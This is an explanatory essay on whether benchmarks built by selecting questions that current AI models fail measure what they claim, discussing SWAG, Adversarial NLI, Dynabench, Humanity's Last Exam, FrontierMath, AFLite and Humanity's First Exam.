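# The validity of benchmarks built adversarially against current AI models

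## What adversarially built benchmarks are and what validity means

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models, with a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and the scores inform decisions about which models to adopt and what to work on next. An adversarially built benchmark is made by trying candidate questions on one or more existing models, often the best available to the builders, and keeping those the models get wrong.

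Building a test adversarially against current models makes it hard for those models, more or less by definition, but doesn't establish what the test measures. A model can fail a question because it lacks the ability the builders had in mind, because the question is ambiguous, or because the official answer is wrong, and these failures all count the same in the final score.

An item is one question or task with everything needed to score it. Each item in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) gives a model the start of a scene from a video caption and four possible continuations. In one item, a woman on a stage takes a seat at a piano, and the model has to pick what she does next: (a) sit on a bench while her sister plays with a doll, (b) smile with someone while the music plays, (c) watch the dancers from the crowd, or (d) nervously set her fingers on the keys. The answer key, the answer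 that counts as correct, is (d). The scorer is the program, model or person that decides whether a response is correct. Here a program can compare the letter the model picked with the key, and guessing gets about 25% of such items right. Some builders use a second AI model to score free-text answers.

Even this item is slightly open to argument. A pianist might well smile at someone while music plays, and a solver who chose (b) for that reason would lose the mark. An item is faulty when a correct solver can lose the mark because of its wording, its key, its scorer or the software environment around the task. The piano item is probably fine, but a small flaw can be enough to make an item faulty.

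### Why builders turned to adversarial construction

A benchmark saturates when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them, and this now happens much faster than it used to. Models took around 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass humans on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial NLI*). GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, saturated within a year, although its creators had thought the methods available then could not solve it (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021, *Dynabench*). By early 2025 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for building a harder exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

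The problem persists. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers create and solve new benchmarks "with clockwork regularity". In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that people know much more about raising scores than about designing frontier tests with meaningful scores.

Selecting the questions that current models fail is an obvious response to saturation, but the method had an earlier purpose, which was to remove unintended clues to the answers. People who write the answers for a language test tend to leave patterns of length and word choice that give away the right one, and a model can learn those patterns instead of doing the task. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues wanted to keep such clues out of SWAG, so they built their filter from deliberately shallow models that picked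 up little beyond style, reasoning that style shouldn't predict what happens next in a video.

Later builders filtered items with the strongest available models instead of shallow ones. Because shallow models can solve items only through shortcuts, filtering with them removes only those items. Filtering with the strongest models removes every item they can solve, whether by a shortcut or by the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

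### From SWAG to Humanity's Last Exam

SWAG had 113,000 items, of which people got 88% right and the models of the time under 60%. BERT, a language model from Google, soon reached 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test with BERT as the adversary model, the model whose failures decide which items stay. They also used longer passages, many from the how-to site WikiHow. On the 70,000 new items, people scored 95.6% and the larger version of BERT scored 47.3%. Zellers and his co-authors concluded that a benchmark of this sort would have to evolve along with the models.

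Nie and colleagues used material written by people instead of machines. A paid writer received a passage and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. The writer kept trying until the model misjudged a statement or the attempts ran out. Other people checked the result. Over three rounds, with stronger models each time, the share of written examples that were confirmed model errors fell from 18% in the first round to just under 9% in the third. The model that the writers attacked in the first round scored 0% on that round's test set because the set consisted of its own mistakes.

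Kiela and colleagues turned the procedure into Dynabench, a public web platform for writing examples against live models. It opened with four tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Humanity's Last Exam later applied the approach to expert knowledge. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Human reviewers considered a question only after several leading models had failed it. At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. *Nature* published a version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026.

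### Three kinds of hard test

Not every hard test comes from selection against a model, and the criticisms of adversarial construction don't hit all hard tests equally.

Adversarial filtering starts from an existing pool of items and removes those that an adversary model answers correctly. SWAG and HellaSwag apply the filter to the wrong answers instead, replacing endings that the adversary could easily tell from the real one. Model-in-the-loop collection has people write items while a model answers them, and keeps the items that the model fails. Adversarial NLI and Dynabench are the standard examples. Humanity's Last Exam roughly fits this category, since the models had to fail each question before its contributor could submit it.

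Other builders ask experts for problems that ought to be beyond current models and don't use the models to select them. The best-known example is *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), a set of hundreds of unpublished problems. Epoch AI, a research group, invited more than 60 mathematicians to help develop them. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, and other mathematicians review each problem. None of the six models tested at launch solved more than 2% of the problems. The difficulty came from the mathematics, and the launch description mentions no step that removed problems because a model had solved them.

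FrontierMath has since become a mixed case. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the questions by April 2025, and Elliot Glazer, who led the work, moved on to a fourth tier that would challenge even academic mathematicians. InsideHook's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages* reports that he offered $7,500 for each problem o4-mini could not solve, which is much closer to writing problems against a current model. The fourth tier is small, though, with 43 problems against 295 in the first three, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

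The main objection to adversarial construction is that it selects for faulty items. When the answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked as failing, so the item is included. This applies to adversarial filtering and to model-in-the-loop collection, although the human checks in Adversarial NLI and Humanity's Last Exam exist partly to catch such cases. It doesn't apply to the first three tiers of FrontierMath. Those problems had errors too (Epoch AI corrected 123 of them in June 2026), but the way they were collected didn't favour faulty ones.

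Another objection is that the scores may depend on which model was used to select the questions. This also applies only to benchmarks where a model played some part in the selection. Kiela and colleagues concede most of this objection. They acknowledge that people who write against one model may fixate on its particular weaknesses, and that nobody can put a future model in the loop. Their remedy was to use several different models at once, though they admitted that this came without guarantees.

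The remaining doubts apply to any test with low scores, however it was built. If the best model gets 2%, we can't tell from that score alone whether a perfect solver would get 100% or 80%. An unfiltered test can also have a faulty scorer, tasks that nobody can complete, or a misleading comparison with people.

### Validity, reliability and difficulty

Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score reflects the ability its builders say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

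Validity belongs to a claim about a score more than to the test itself. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They are less comfortable when people read the same score as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue more generally in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score on its own measures, at best, performance on one dataset and one concrete learning problem, and that any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) had already made a similar complaint about GLUE and ImageNet, which many researchers treated as measures of general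 language or visual understanding. They argued that no finite and specific set of tasks could represent such general abilities.

Validity is easy to confuse with reliability and difficulty. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and difficult if test-takers get few items right. A test can be both reliable and difficult and still measure the wrong thing.

Suppose someone wants to test arithmetic and writes 100 additions of three-digit numbers, but requires the answers in Roman numerals. A model takes the test five times and gets 11 or 12 right each time, so the test is hard and very reliable. When the builder allows ordinary digits, the model gets 98. Nearly all the difficulty came from the notation, which repeating the original test would not have revealed. Keeping only the items the model failed would have made the test even harder, but it would still have mainly tested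 Roman numerals.

Real benchmarks can have milder versions of this problem. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output such as JSON, a data format for programs. A model that could answer a question correctly can still fail it by getting the format wrong.

SWAG is the clearest documented case in this line of benchmarks, and its error made models look better than they were. To find out how BERT had done so well, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues trained and tested it on altered versions of the items. BERT scored 86.7% with the full item. When they removed the opening scene and left only the four endings, it still scored 74.8%, although common sense can't identify the right ending without the scene. When they also shuffled the words inside each ending, it scored 60.4%. The most likely explanation is that BERT had mostly learned to tell human-written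 endings from machine-written ones. SWAG's adversarial filtering was meant to prevent this, but the shallow models used in the filter missed traces that a stronger model could find. Filtering against one set of models therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining items test the intended ability.

Researchers can also look for a mismatch by comparing benchmarks with one another. Two tests of the same ability should put models in a similar order, which psychologists call convergent validity, and tests of different abilities should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, frequently agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared an answer format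 agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a subject. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. Two "reasoning" benchmarks may disagree because one of them is bad, or because their builders meant different things by the word.

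A low score on an adversarially built test can still be meaningful, but it isn't evidence that the test is valid, because the way the questions were selected would have produced low scores whether or not the test was valid. Phan and colleagues describe the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam as "partially by design" and warn against treating small changes near zero as progress. They also say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions but would not, by itself, show the ability to do research independently.

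### How often builders argue for validity

Bean and colleagues tried to measure how much attention benchmark builders pay to validity. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini then screened them for relevance, leaving 522. On a sample of 50 articles that people had also labelled, the model's screening reached an F1 score of 84%, a measure that combines missed articles and false alarms. Then 29 expert reviewers checked the 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

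The reviewers coded every article with a shared list of questions about the ability the builders wanted to measure, the task they chose, the way they scored it, and the claims they drew from the results. One reviewer coded each article, and a second converted the answers into simpler categories, which the first then checked.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined the ability their benchmark was meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore rested on an uncontested definition. In 53.4% of the articles, there was some evidence that the benchmark measured what its builders intended. About a third compared the results with a human baseline, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

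The percentages are approximate, even though they are given with decimals. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a fair number of these judgements could have gone the other way. The standard for "evidence" was also low, since a statement that an article's tasks came from real use could be enough to meet it. The conference sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything after 2024, including Humanity's Last Exam.

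## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Before a benchmark's builders can argue that it is valid, they have to say what its score is meant to show. People mostly use scores to show how able a model is in absolute terms, which of two models is better, that a certain kind of failure exists, or how fast models are improving. Keeping only the items that a model fails makes a benchmark very bad for measuring absolute ability and rather good for finding failures. Its value for comparing models and measuring progress falls in between, and depends a lot on what the builders report.

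### How able a model is

Suppose a model answers 95% of a pool of questions correctly, and a builder keeps the other 5% as a test. The model will score 0% on that test if it gives the same answers again. A model that got only 60% of the pool right would also score 0% on a test of its own failures, so the two scores don't show how much better the first model is.

In the talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Samuel Bowman argues that absolute scores are meaningless as a measure of performance when a test set consists entirely of one system's failures. Such a test set can be built against any test-taker who makes some errors or debatable judgements, including people. A builder could collect questions on which a particular group of people scores 0% at a language task, and it would be silly to conclude that those people have no competence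 at it. Models similar to the targeted system will also score low, because they make similar mistakes.

The argument is much weaker for high scores. If a new model gets 95% of a filtered test right, and the answer key is correct, the filter can't explain the success. The model can evidently answer items of that kind, although it may still lack skills that the test no longer covers because of the filtering.

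Bowman worries that people will take the low scores at face value. He calls the result underclaiming, meaning unjustified negative messages about what current systems can do, and argues against it in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). One of his reasons is that a scientific field shouldn't accept claims without good evidence. Another is that some people hope to limit the harm from biased or untrustworthy systems by arguing that the systems don't work. Bowman thinks this backfires, because the companies that run the systems can see that they do work and may then ignore researchers' other concerns. He also expects the largest effects of language technology, such as abrupt mass unemployment, to come from systems that work very well. Preparing for these effects takes years, and researchers who keep hearing that models are poor have little reason to start.

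To support a claim about absolute ability, a builder would need to report scores on an unfiltered sample from the same source and the share of items the filter removed. Bowman would rather drop the filter. He recommends deciding which language phenomena and subjects matter, hiring careful workers to collect a representative sample of them, and checking every item thoroughly. This is slow, but he thinks it is affordable because benchmarks no longer need large training sets and the test itself can be small.

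### Which of two models is better

Suppose models A, B and C answer the same 1,000 questions and their mistakes are unrelated. A and B each get 900 right, and C gets 700. On a benchmark made of the 100 questions A failed, A scores 0%, B about 90% and C about 70%, so C beats A despite getting fewer of the original questions right. If the benchmark were made of B's failures instead, A would score about 90% and B 0%.

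Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that building a benchmark against a particular model gives researchers a bad incentive. A new model can reach the top of the leaderboard by making different mistakes from that adversary model, without making fewer. A developer could even aim for this by training only on text that the adversary was not trained on.

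They propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

- **Validity.** A better score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task, which requires items covering the full range of relevant language and skills.
- **Reliable labels.** The answer key should be correct, and the builders should deal properly with questions on which reasonable people disagree. Bowman and Dahl's example is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich".
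- **Statistical power.** The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect any difference between models that matters.
- **No reward for bias.** Of two otherwise equal models, the one without harmful social biases should do better.

Adversarial selection helps with statistical power. Researchers need a far larger test to detect an improvement when models get 98% of items right than when models get 80% right, so a hard test can be smaller. Adversarial selection can both help and harm validity. The filter can remove items that a trivial clue makes easy, but it also removes items that test skills the adversary model has mastered. If the adversary handles negation perfectly, no item that tests negation will survive, and a later model that is bad at negation won't lose marks for it. The procedure doesn't correct labels or discourage bias.

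Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark of broad language understanding met all four standards at the time, so failing one of them doesn't distinguish adversarial tests from the rest. A more specific problem is that rankings can change when the builder changes the adversary. A builder who wants to rank models should at least name the adversary, leave it out of the ranking, and mark models closely related to it in the results.

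Bowman and Dahl would accept a different kind of adversarial comparison. People would try to fool each of several models, and the organisers would compare how hard it was to find valid failures in each, so no model's mistakes would define the test for the others.

### Whether a failure exists

Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, were mainly interested in worst-case performance. A standard test measures a model's average performance on a fixed set of examples, but models with excellent averages were failing on simple examples outside those sets. Anyone using a model in a critical system needs to know about such failures, and people who can probe the live model may find some that a static test misses.

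Some researchers considered sentiment analysis solved. The task is to decide whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Over three rounds, Dynabench collected 19,975 examples from people trying to fool a sentiment model, and other people confirmed that the model had misclassified 35% of them. The confirmed error rate for Dynabench's other three tasks ranged from 33% to 44%.

Adversarial selection doesn't weaken a claim that failures exist. One confirmed case is enough to refute the claim that a model never makes a certain mistake, however hard someone searched for it. The builder should report the exact model and settings, how many attempts the search took, and how people confirmed the error. Confirmation is needed because, as Bowman notes, common interfaces for writing adversarial examples make it easy for a writer to accidentally decide a subjective case against the model. Such a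 case shows only that the writer and the model disagree about the label, which doesn't prove that the model failed.

Bowman and the Dynabench team are therefore addressing different claims in much of their dispute. Bowman accepts that adversarial collection is promising for analysing models, gathering training data and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Kiela and colleagues concede that using only adversarial examples makes an unnatural dataset more likely. Ideally, they would add natural examples so that an evaluation covers both the average and the worst case.

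They do disagree about absolute ability, though. Kiela and colleagues say their error rates clearly demonstrate that language processing is "far from solved". They also cite the near-chance score of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on Adversarial NLI as evidence that models were still far from human performance on that task. The error rates are better evidence. They cover all the examples that people wrote, including those the model got right, so selecting the model's failures didn't fix the rates in advance. They show how often people who are trying to fool a model succeed, which is close to the competition that Bowman and Dahl accept, but not how often the model fails in ordinary use. GPT-3's score came from items that other models had failed, and here Bowman's objection seems largely right. Nothing forced GPT-3 to fail, because it wasn't the adversary, but its score still depended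 on how closely its mistakes matched those of the models that were.

### How fast models improve

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* presents Humanity's Last Exam as a way to track rapid progress. Leading models did very badly at first, but Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported a score of 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3. Most of this large rise is probably real improvement. But the University of Sydney (2026) points out that the selection of questions had pushed the first scores down.

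Scores on a benchmark built this way would rise somewhat even if models did not improve. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. If it fails when the builder tries the question, the question goes into the test. When the same model takes the finished test, it has a 50% chance of answering that question correctly, so on a test made of such questions its score would rise from zero although the model has not changed. The first gains after filtering therefore exaggerate progress, and comparisons among models released after the questions were selected are safer.

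Benchmarks that add new rounds have a further difficulty. Each round is a different test, so scores from different rounds aren't comparable. Kiela and colleagues accept this and recommend testing models on all the rounds, plus any good static test. Their hate speech project shows how this can work. Over four rounds, people found it harder to fool the models, and the later models had the highest accuracy on every round's data. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. This result is the most convincing, because HateCheck wasn't built from the project's own model failures.

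A builder who wants to claim progress should keep the items and the scorer fixed, name the models used to select the items, and show that scores also rose on a test not filtered against models.

### Accuracy by difficulty

A model may score lower on an adversarial test than on an ordinary one because the test is harder or because the model is worse. The two explanations can be confused, especially when the model was also trained on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) proposed separating them by plotting accuracy against item difficulty.

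A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = Σ p(h) × R(h)

Here h is a level of difficulty, p(h) is the share of items at that level, and R(h) is the model's accuracy on them. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy items and 40% of hard ones right. It scores 84% on a test where 80% of the items are easy and the rest are hard, but 56.5% on a test where only 30% are easy. The score is 27.5 points lower on the second test, although R(h) is the same on both. If the model had become worse, R(h) would have fallen for at least some levels of difficulty.

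Mehrbakhsh and colleagues rated the difficulty of images in three standard sets by how often a population of models got them wrong. They made adversarial versions of the sets with more of the hardest images. A neural network trained and tested on the ordinary version of CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, scored 77.1%, while a network of the same type trained and tested on an adversarial version scored 69.1%. From the second network's accuracy at each level of difficulty, they estimated that it would score 76.4% on ordinary images. It actually scored 76.7%, so nearly all of the drop came from the harder test.

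By contrast, a simpler network really was worse after training on a version of the data that also left out many of the easiest images. It scored 24.6% on the adversarial test and 24.5% on ordinary images, where the same network scored 43.2% after ordinary training.

The calculation only works if the hard items in the adversarial test are a fair sample of the hard items in the original pool. When Mehrbakhsh and colleagues changed the mix of image categories among the hard items, one estimate was 78.8%, while the true value was 75.0%. Most adversarial benchmarks violate the condition more seriously. If a builder keeps whatever one particular model fails, the items left at each difficulty level are the ones that model is weak on. When people write new questions to fool a model, there may be no original pool.

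Measuring difficulty by how often models fail also confuses hard items with faulty ones, because an item with a wrong answer key will look extremely difficult. Even so, a builder who filters a known pool could keep a random sample of the rejected items and publish accuracy by difficulty for both that sample and the benchmark items. This would take little extra work, and readers could see how much of a low score came from the filter.

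### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, is meant to measure how reliably models do elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that change details but keep the same underlying task. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in an image, and a variant asks for the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

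Reviewers applied three criteria to every seed. "Simplicity" meant that the task and the failure were easy to explain, and "Relatability" meant that people could solve the task without special expertise. "Shock Value" meant that a failure by a leading model would look absurd given what else the model can do.

Each model gets six tries at every prompt, and the main score estimates how often it would get all sixteen right if it tried each of a family's four prompts four times. If c of the six tries at a prompt are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. That is 1 if all six are correct, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of its four prompts' values. Under this strict scoring, a model that gets 23 of a family's 24 tries right scores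 33% on that family.

Across the 18 models in the main comparison, scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. But when one success in sixteen tries was enough, every model scored at least 98.5%. The table shows some of these results, and results for older models from the panel that the builders used to select prompts.

| Model | On the selection panel? | Single try correct | All sixteen correct |
|---|---|---|---|
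| GPT-6.2 Astra | No | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | No | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | No | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 84.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 83.6% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 60.0% | 24.6% |

The builders kept only prompts that made a model fail. For each seed, they gave five models four tries each and required at least one error. For the variants, they added two more models and again required at least one error. They discarded six of the 321 seeds because they couldn't write four variants that made a model fail. Later, when they cut each family from five prompts to four, they dropped a variant that their checks had flagged or, if none was flagged, a redundant one that models passed most often.

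Keeping a variant if any of the seven models' 28 tries fails is a much weaker filter than requiring every model to fail, so the panel models score well above zero. But it still affects measured reliability. If every model had a 95% chance of getting a variant right on each try, the variant would stay about 76% of the time. If the chance were 99.9%, it would stay less than 3% of the time. The filter therefore mainly removes prompts that models almost never get wrong, which are the ones that would raise a reliability score.

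Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts aren't a uniform sample of everyday queries. They point out that 16 of the 18 models, including all the leading ones, came out after data collection ended, and that models do about equally well on seeds and variants. The release dates are good evidence that the test doesn't just capture the panel's own mistakes. The similar scores on seeds and variants are weaker evidence, because both kinds of prompt had to make a panel model fail. A sample of elementary prompts that the panel always got right would be a better comparison.

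It is also unclear how much of the score measures inconsistency. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the share was far higher. It had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four tries at a prompt right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right, so its results hardly varied between tries. These figures imply that it was consistently wrong on about 11 of the 544 prompts and almost perfectly reliable on the rest. One faulty prompt of this kind can lower a model's score by about 0.7 points, so three or four would explain a good part of the remaining 7.6 points.

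After people had tried the seeds, the builders audited the 251 remaining families and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguity, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. In a later check, an AI judge considered only 3% of the responses marked wrong to be possibly correct or defensible.

The benchmark is strong evidence that leading models still fail at some very simple tasks. In one family on spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Comparisons between the newer models are also reasonable, but the panel for the variants had three Gemini models, three Claude models and only one from OpenAI, so the prompts may be somewhat harder for the successors of the Gemini and Claude models. The rise from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra is more trustworthy evidence of progress than the much larger rise from GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 helped select the prompts.

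The benchmark can't show how often a model fails at everyday tasks, because its builders chose prompts that models sometimes fail. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, wrote that even the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", but that figure counts a prompt as failed unless the model gets all sixteen tries right. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of the time. More such prompts may follow, since Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the benchmark launched with a public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

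## Selecting questions that current models fail

A benchmark builder can find questions that models fail by filtering an existing pool, by paying people to write new ones against a live model, or by asking experts for questions and accepting only those that a panel of models gets wrong. All three methods produce low scores, but they differ in how much the selection depends on luck and in whether anyone would notice a bad question.

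### Filtering an existing pool with AFLite

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", is a program that removes predictable items from a pool. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a set of common-sense puzzles. In one puzzle, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver has to say which of them had less time to get ready for school. Writers produced the puzzles in pairs, and the other puzzle in this pair replaces "less" with "more", which changes the answer.

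AFLite was meant to catch patterns that people repeat without noticing when they write puzzles in bulk. For example, it discarded a pair of sentences about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can work out what "them" refers to in both by matching the pleasant word to what the monkey loved and the unpleasant word to what it ignored. If enough puzzles share this structure, a model can learn the trick from some and use it on the rest.

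The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a language model on a small share of the items, then use it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers that represents its content. Discard the items used for training.
2. Split the pool at random, many times over. For each split, train a simple classifier on one part to predict the correct answers from the numbers, and test it on the other part.
3. Give each item a score, which is the share of predictions about it that were correct. Only classifiers that didn't train on the item count.
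4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as they are above a threshold.
5. Repeat with the items that are left, and stop when few of them are above the threshold.

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues used RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, as the language model. They trained it on 6,000 items, which left 47,000. In each pass, they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 items each and removed up to 500 items that at least 75% of the classifiers tested on them got right. At the start, about 50 of the 64 classifiers tested each item, so an item could be removed if about 38 of them got it right. After about 70 passes, 12,282 items remained. Each classifier then trained on most of the pool, and only about 12 tested each item, so the last removals were based on much less evidence than the first.

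AFLite uses deliberately weak classifiers that can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers representing each item. When they predict an answer correctly, the item probably shares a fairly simple pattern with the others. This is a different test from whether RoBERTa can solve the item. But AFLite can't distinguish a pattern that is a shortcut from one that is part of the skill the builder wants to test.

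Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later worked out the theory and tested the method on other datasets. They define the bias in a set of items S as the accuracy to expect from a classifier that trains on part of the set and predicts the rest:

R(S) = average, over random test parts T, of the accuracy on T after training on S without T

An ideal filter would find the subset of a given size with the lowest R(S). There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite uses a heuristic aimed at getting close to the ideal, removing the most predictable items in batches.

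Le Bras and colleagues ran their main experiment on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the solver has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this, because RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. Repeated filtering also contributed to the drop. RoBERTa scored 72.1% when they used a single model and removed the most predictable pairs all at once.

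The filter removed at least some shortcuts. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so couldn't do the task properly, scored 72.0% before filtering and 48.5% after. Training on filtered data also helped on part of HANS, a separate test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. RoBERTa scored 94.1% there after training on 182,000 filtered pairs, compared with 88.4% after training on the full set and 56.6% after training on a random sample of the same size.

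The filter also removed good items that were merely easy. In one discarded pair, the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the second is "A man smiles." Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering. Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples, which would lower human accuracy, but a larger share of debatable pairs would also lower it.

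### Writing against a live model

Adversarial NLI, which uses the same task as SNLI, recruited its writers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Each writer received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", for the statement they had to write. After each try, they saw the probability the model gave each label, which gave them some idea of what to change. They had up to five tries per passage and label in the first round and ten in later rounds. Writers who succeeded also explained why they thought the model had failed.

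Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds became harder and added a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and whose label other people then confirmed. Without this check, the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to write a statement whose label was wrong or arguable.

Nie and colleagues had two people other than the writer label every statement that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the item counted as valid. If only one did, a third person broke the tie. If the two agreed with each other but not with the writer, their label replaced the writer's, and the item could go only into the training data. The team discarded items on which nobody agreed and built the test sets entirely from confirmed model errors.

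This check removed a lot:

| Round | Model disagreed with the writer | People confirmed a model error | Share of disagreements not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 38% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 51% |

In the later rounds, other people didn't support the labels on about half of the items the model appeared to get wrong. As the model improved, its disagreement with a label became weaker evidence that the model was wrong. This is a strong argument for having people check the items that survive the filter, since without the check these mislabeled items would have made up about half of the later test items.

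In the first round, writers tried to fool BERT, which had been trained on SNLI and a similar dataset, using passages from Wikipedia. For the second round, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa and added the first round's data to its training. They trained several copies that differed only in their random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. For the third round, they retrained the copies with the second round's data included and added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. Writers needed an average of 3.4 tries to fool the model in the first round and 6.4 in each of the other two.

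### Humanity's Last Exam

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam submitted each question with an answer and a detailed solution. The question first had to prove too difficult for a panel of models. Text questions went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Questions with images went only to the first four, because the other two couldn't read images. GPT-4o then judged whether each response matched the contributor's answer.

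When a question required an exact answer, every model had to fail. The rule for multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam, allowed for lucky guesses, and Phan and colleagues describe it in two ways. In one version, all models but one had to fail. In the other, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. For a text question with five options, the two versions give the same result, because one correct response out of six is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. For an image question, one correct response out of four is 25%, so only the first version would let it through.

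Contributors had good reasons to keep trying. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each, the next 500 won $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, some of which were presumably revisions of earlier ones. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. Of these, 2,500 went into the public exam and others into a private set.

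The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question got between one and three reviews. The instructions told reviewers to look for:

- a precise question with one objectively correct answer
- original material that a simple web search wouldn't turn up
- a level of difficulty that was usually graduate or above
- a real failure by the models, because the automatic comparison sometimes marked correct responses as wrong

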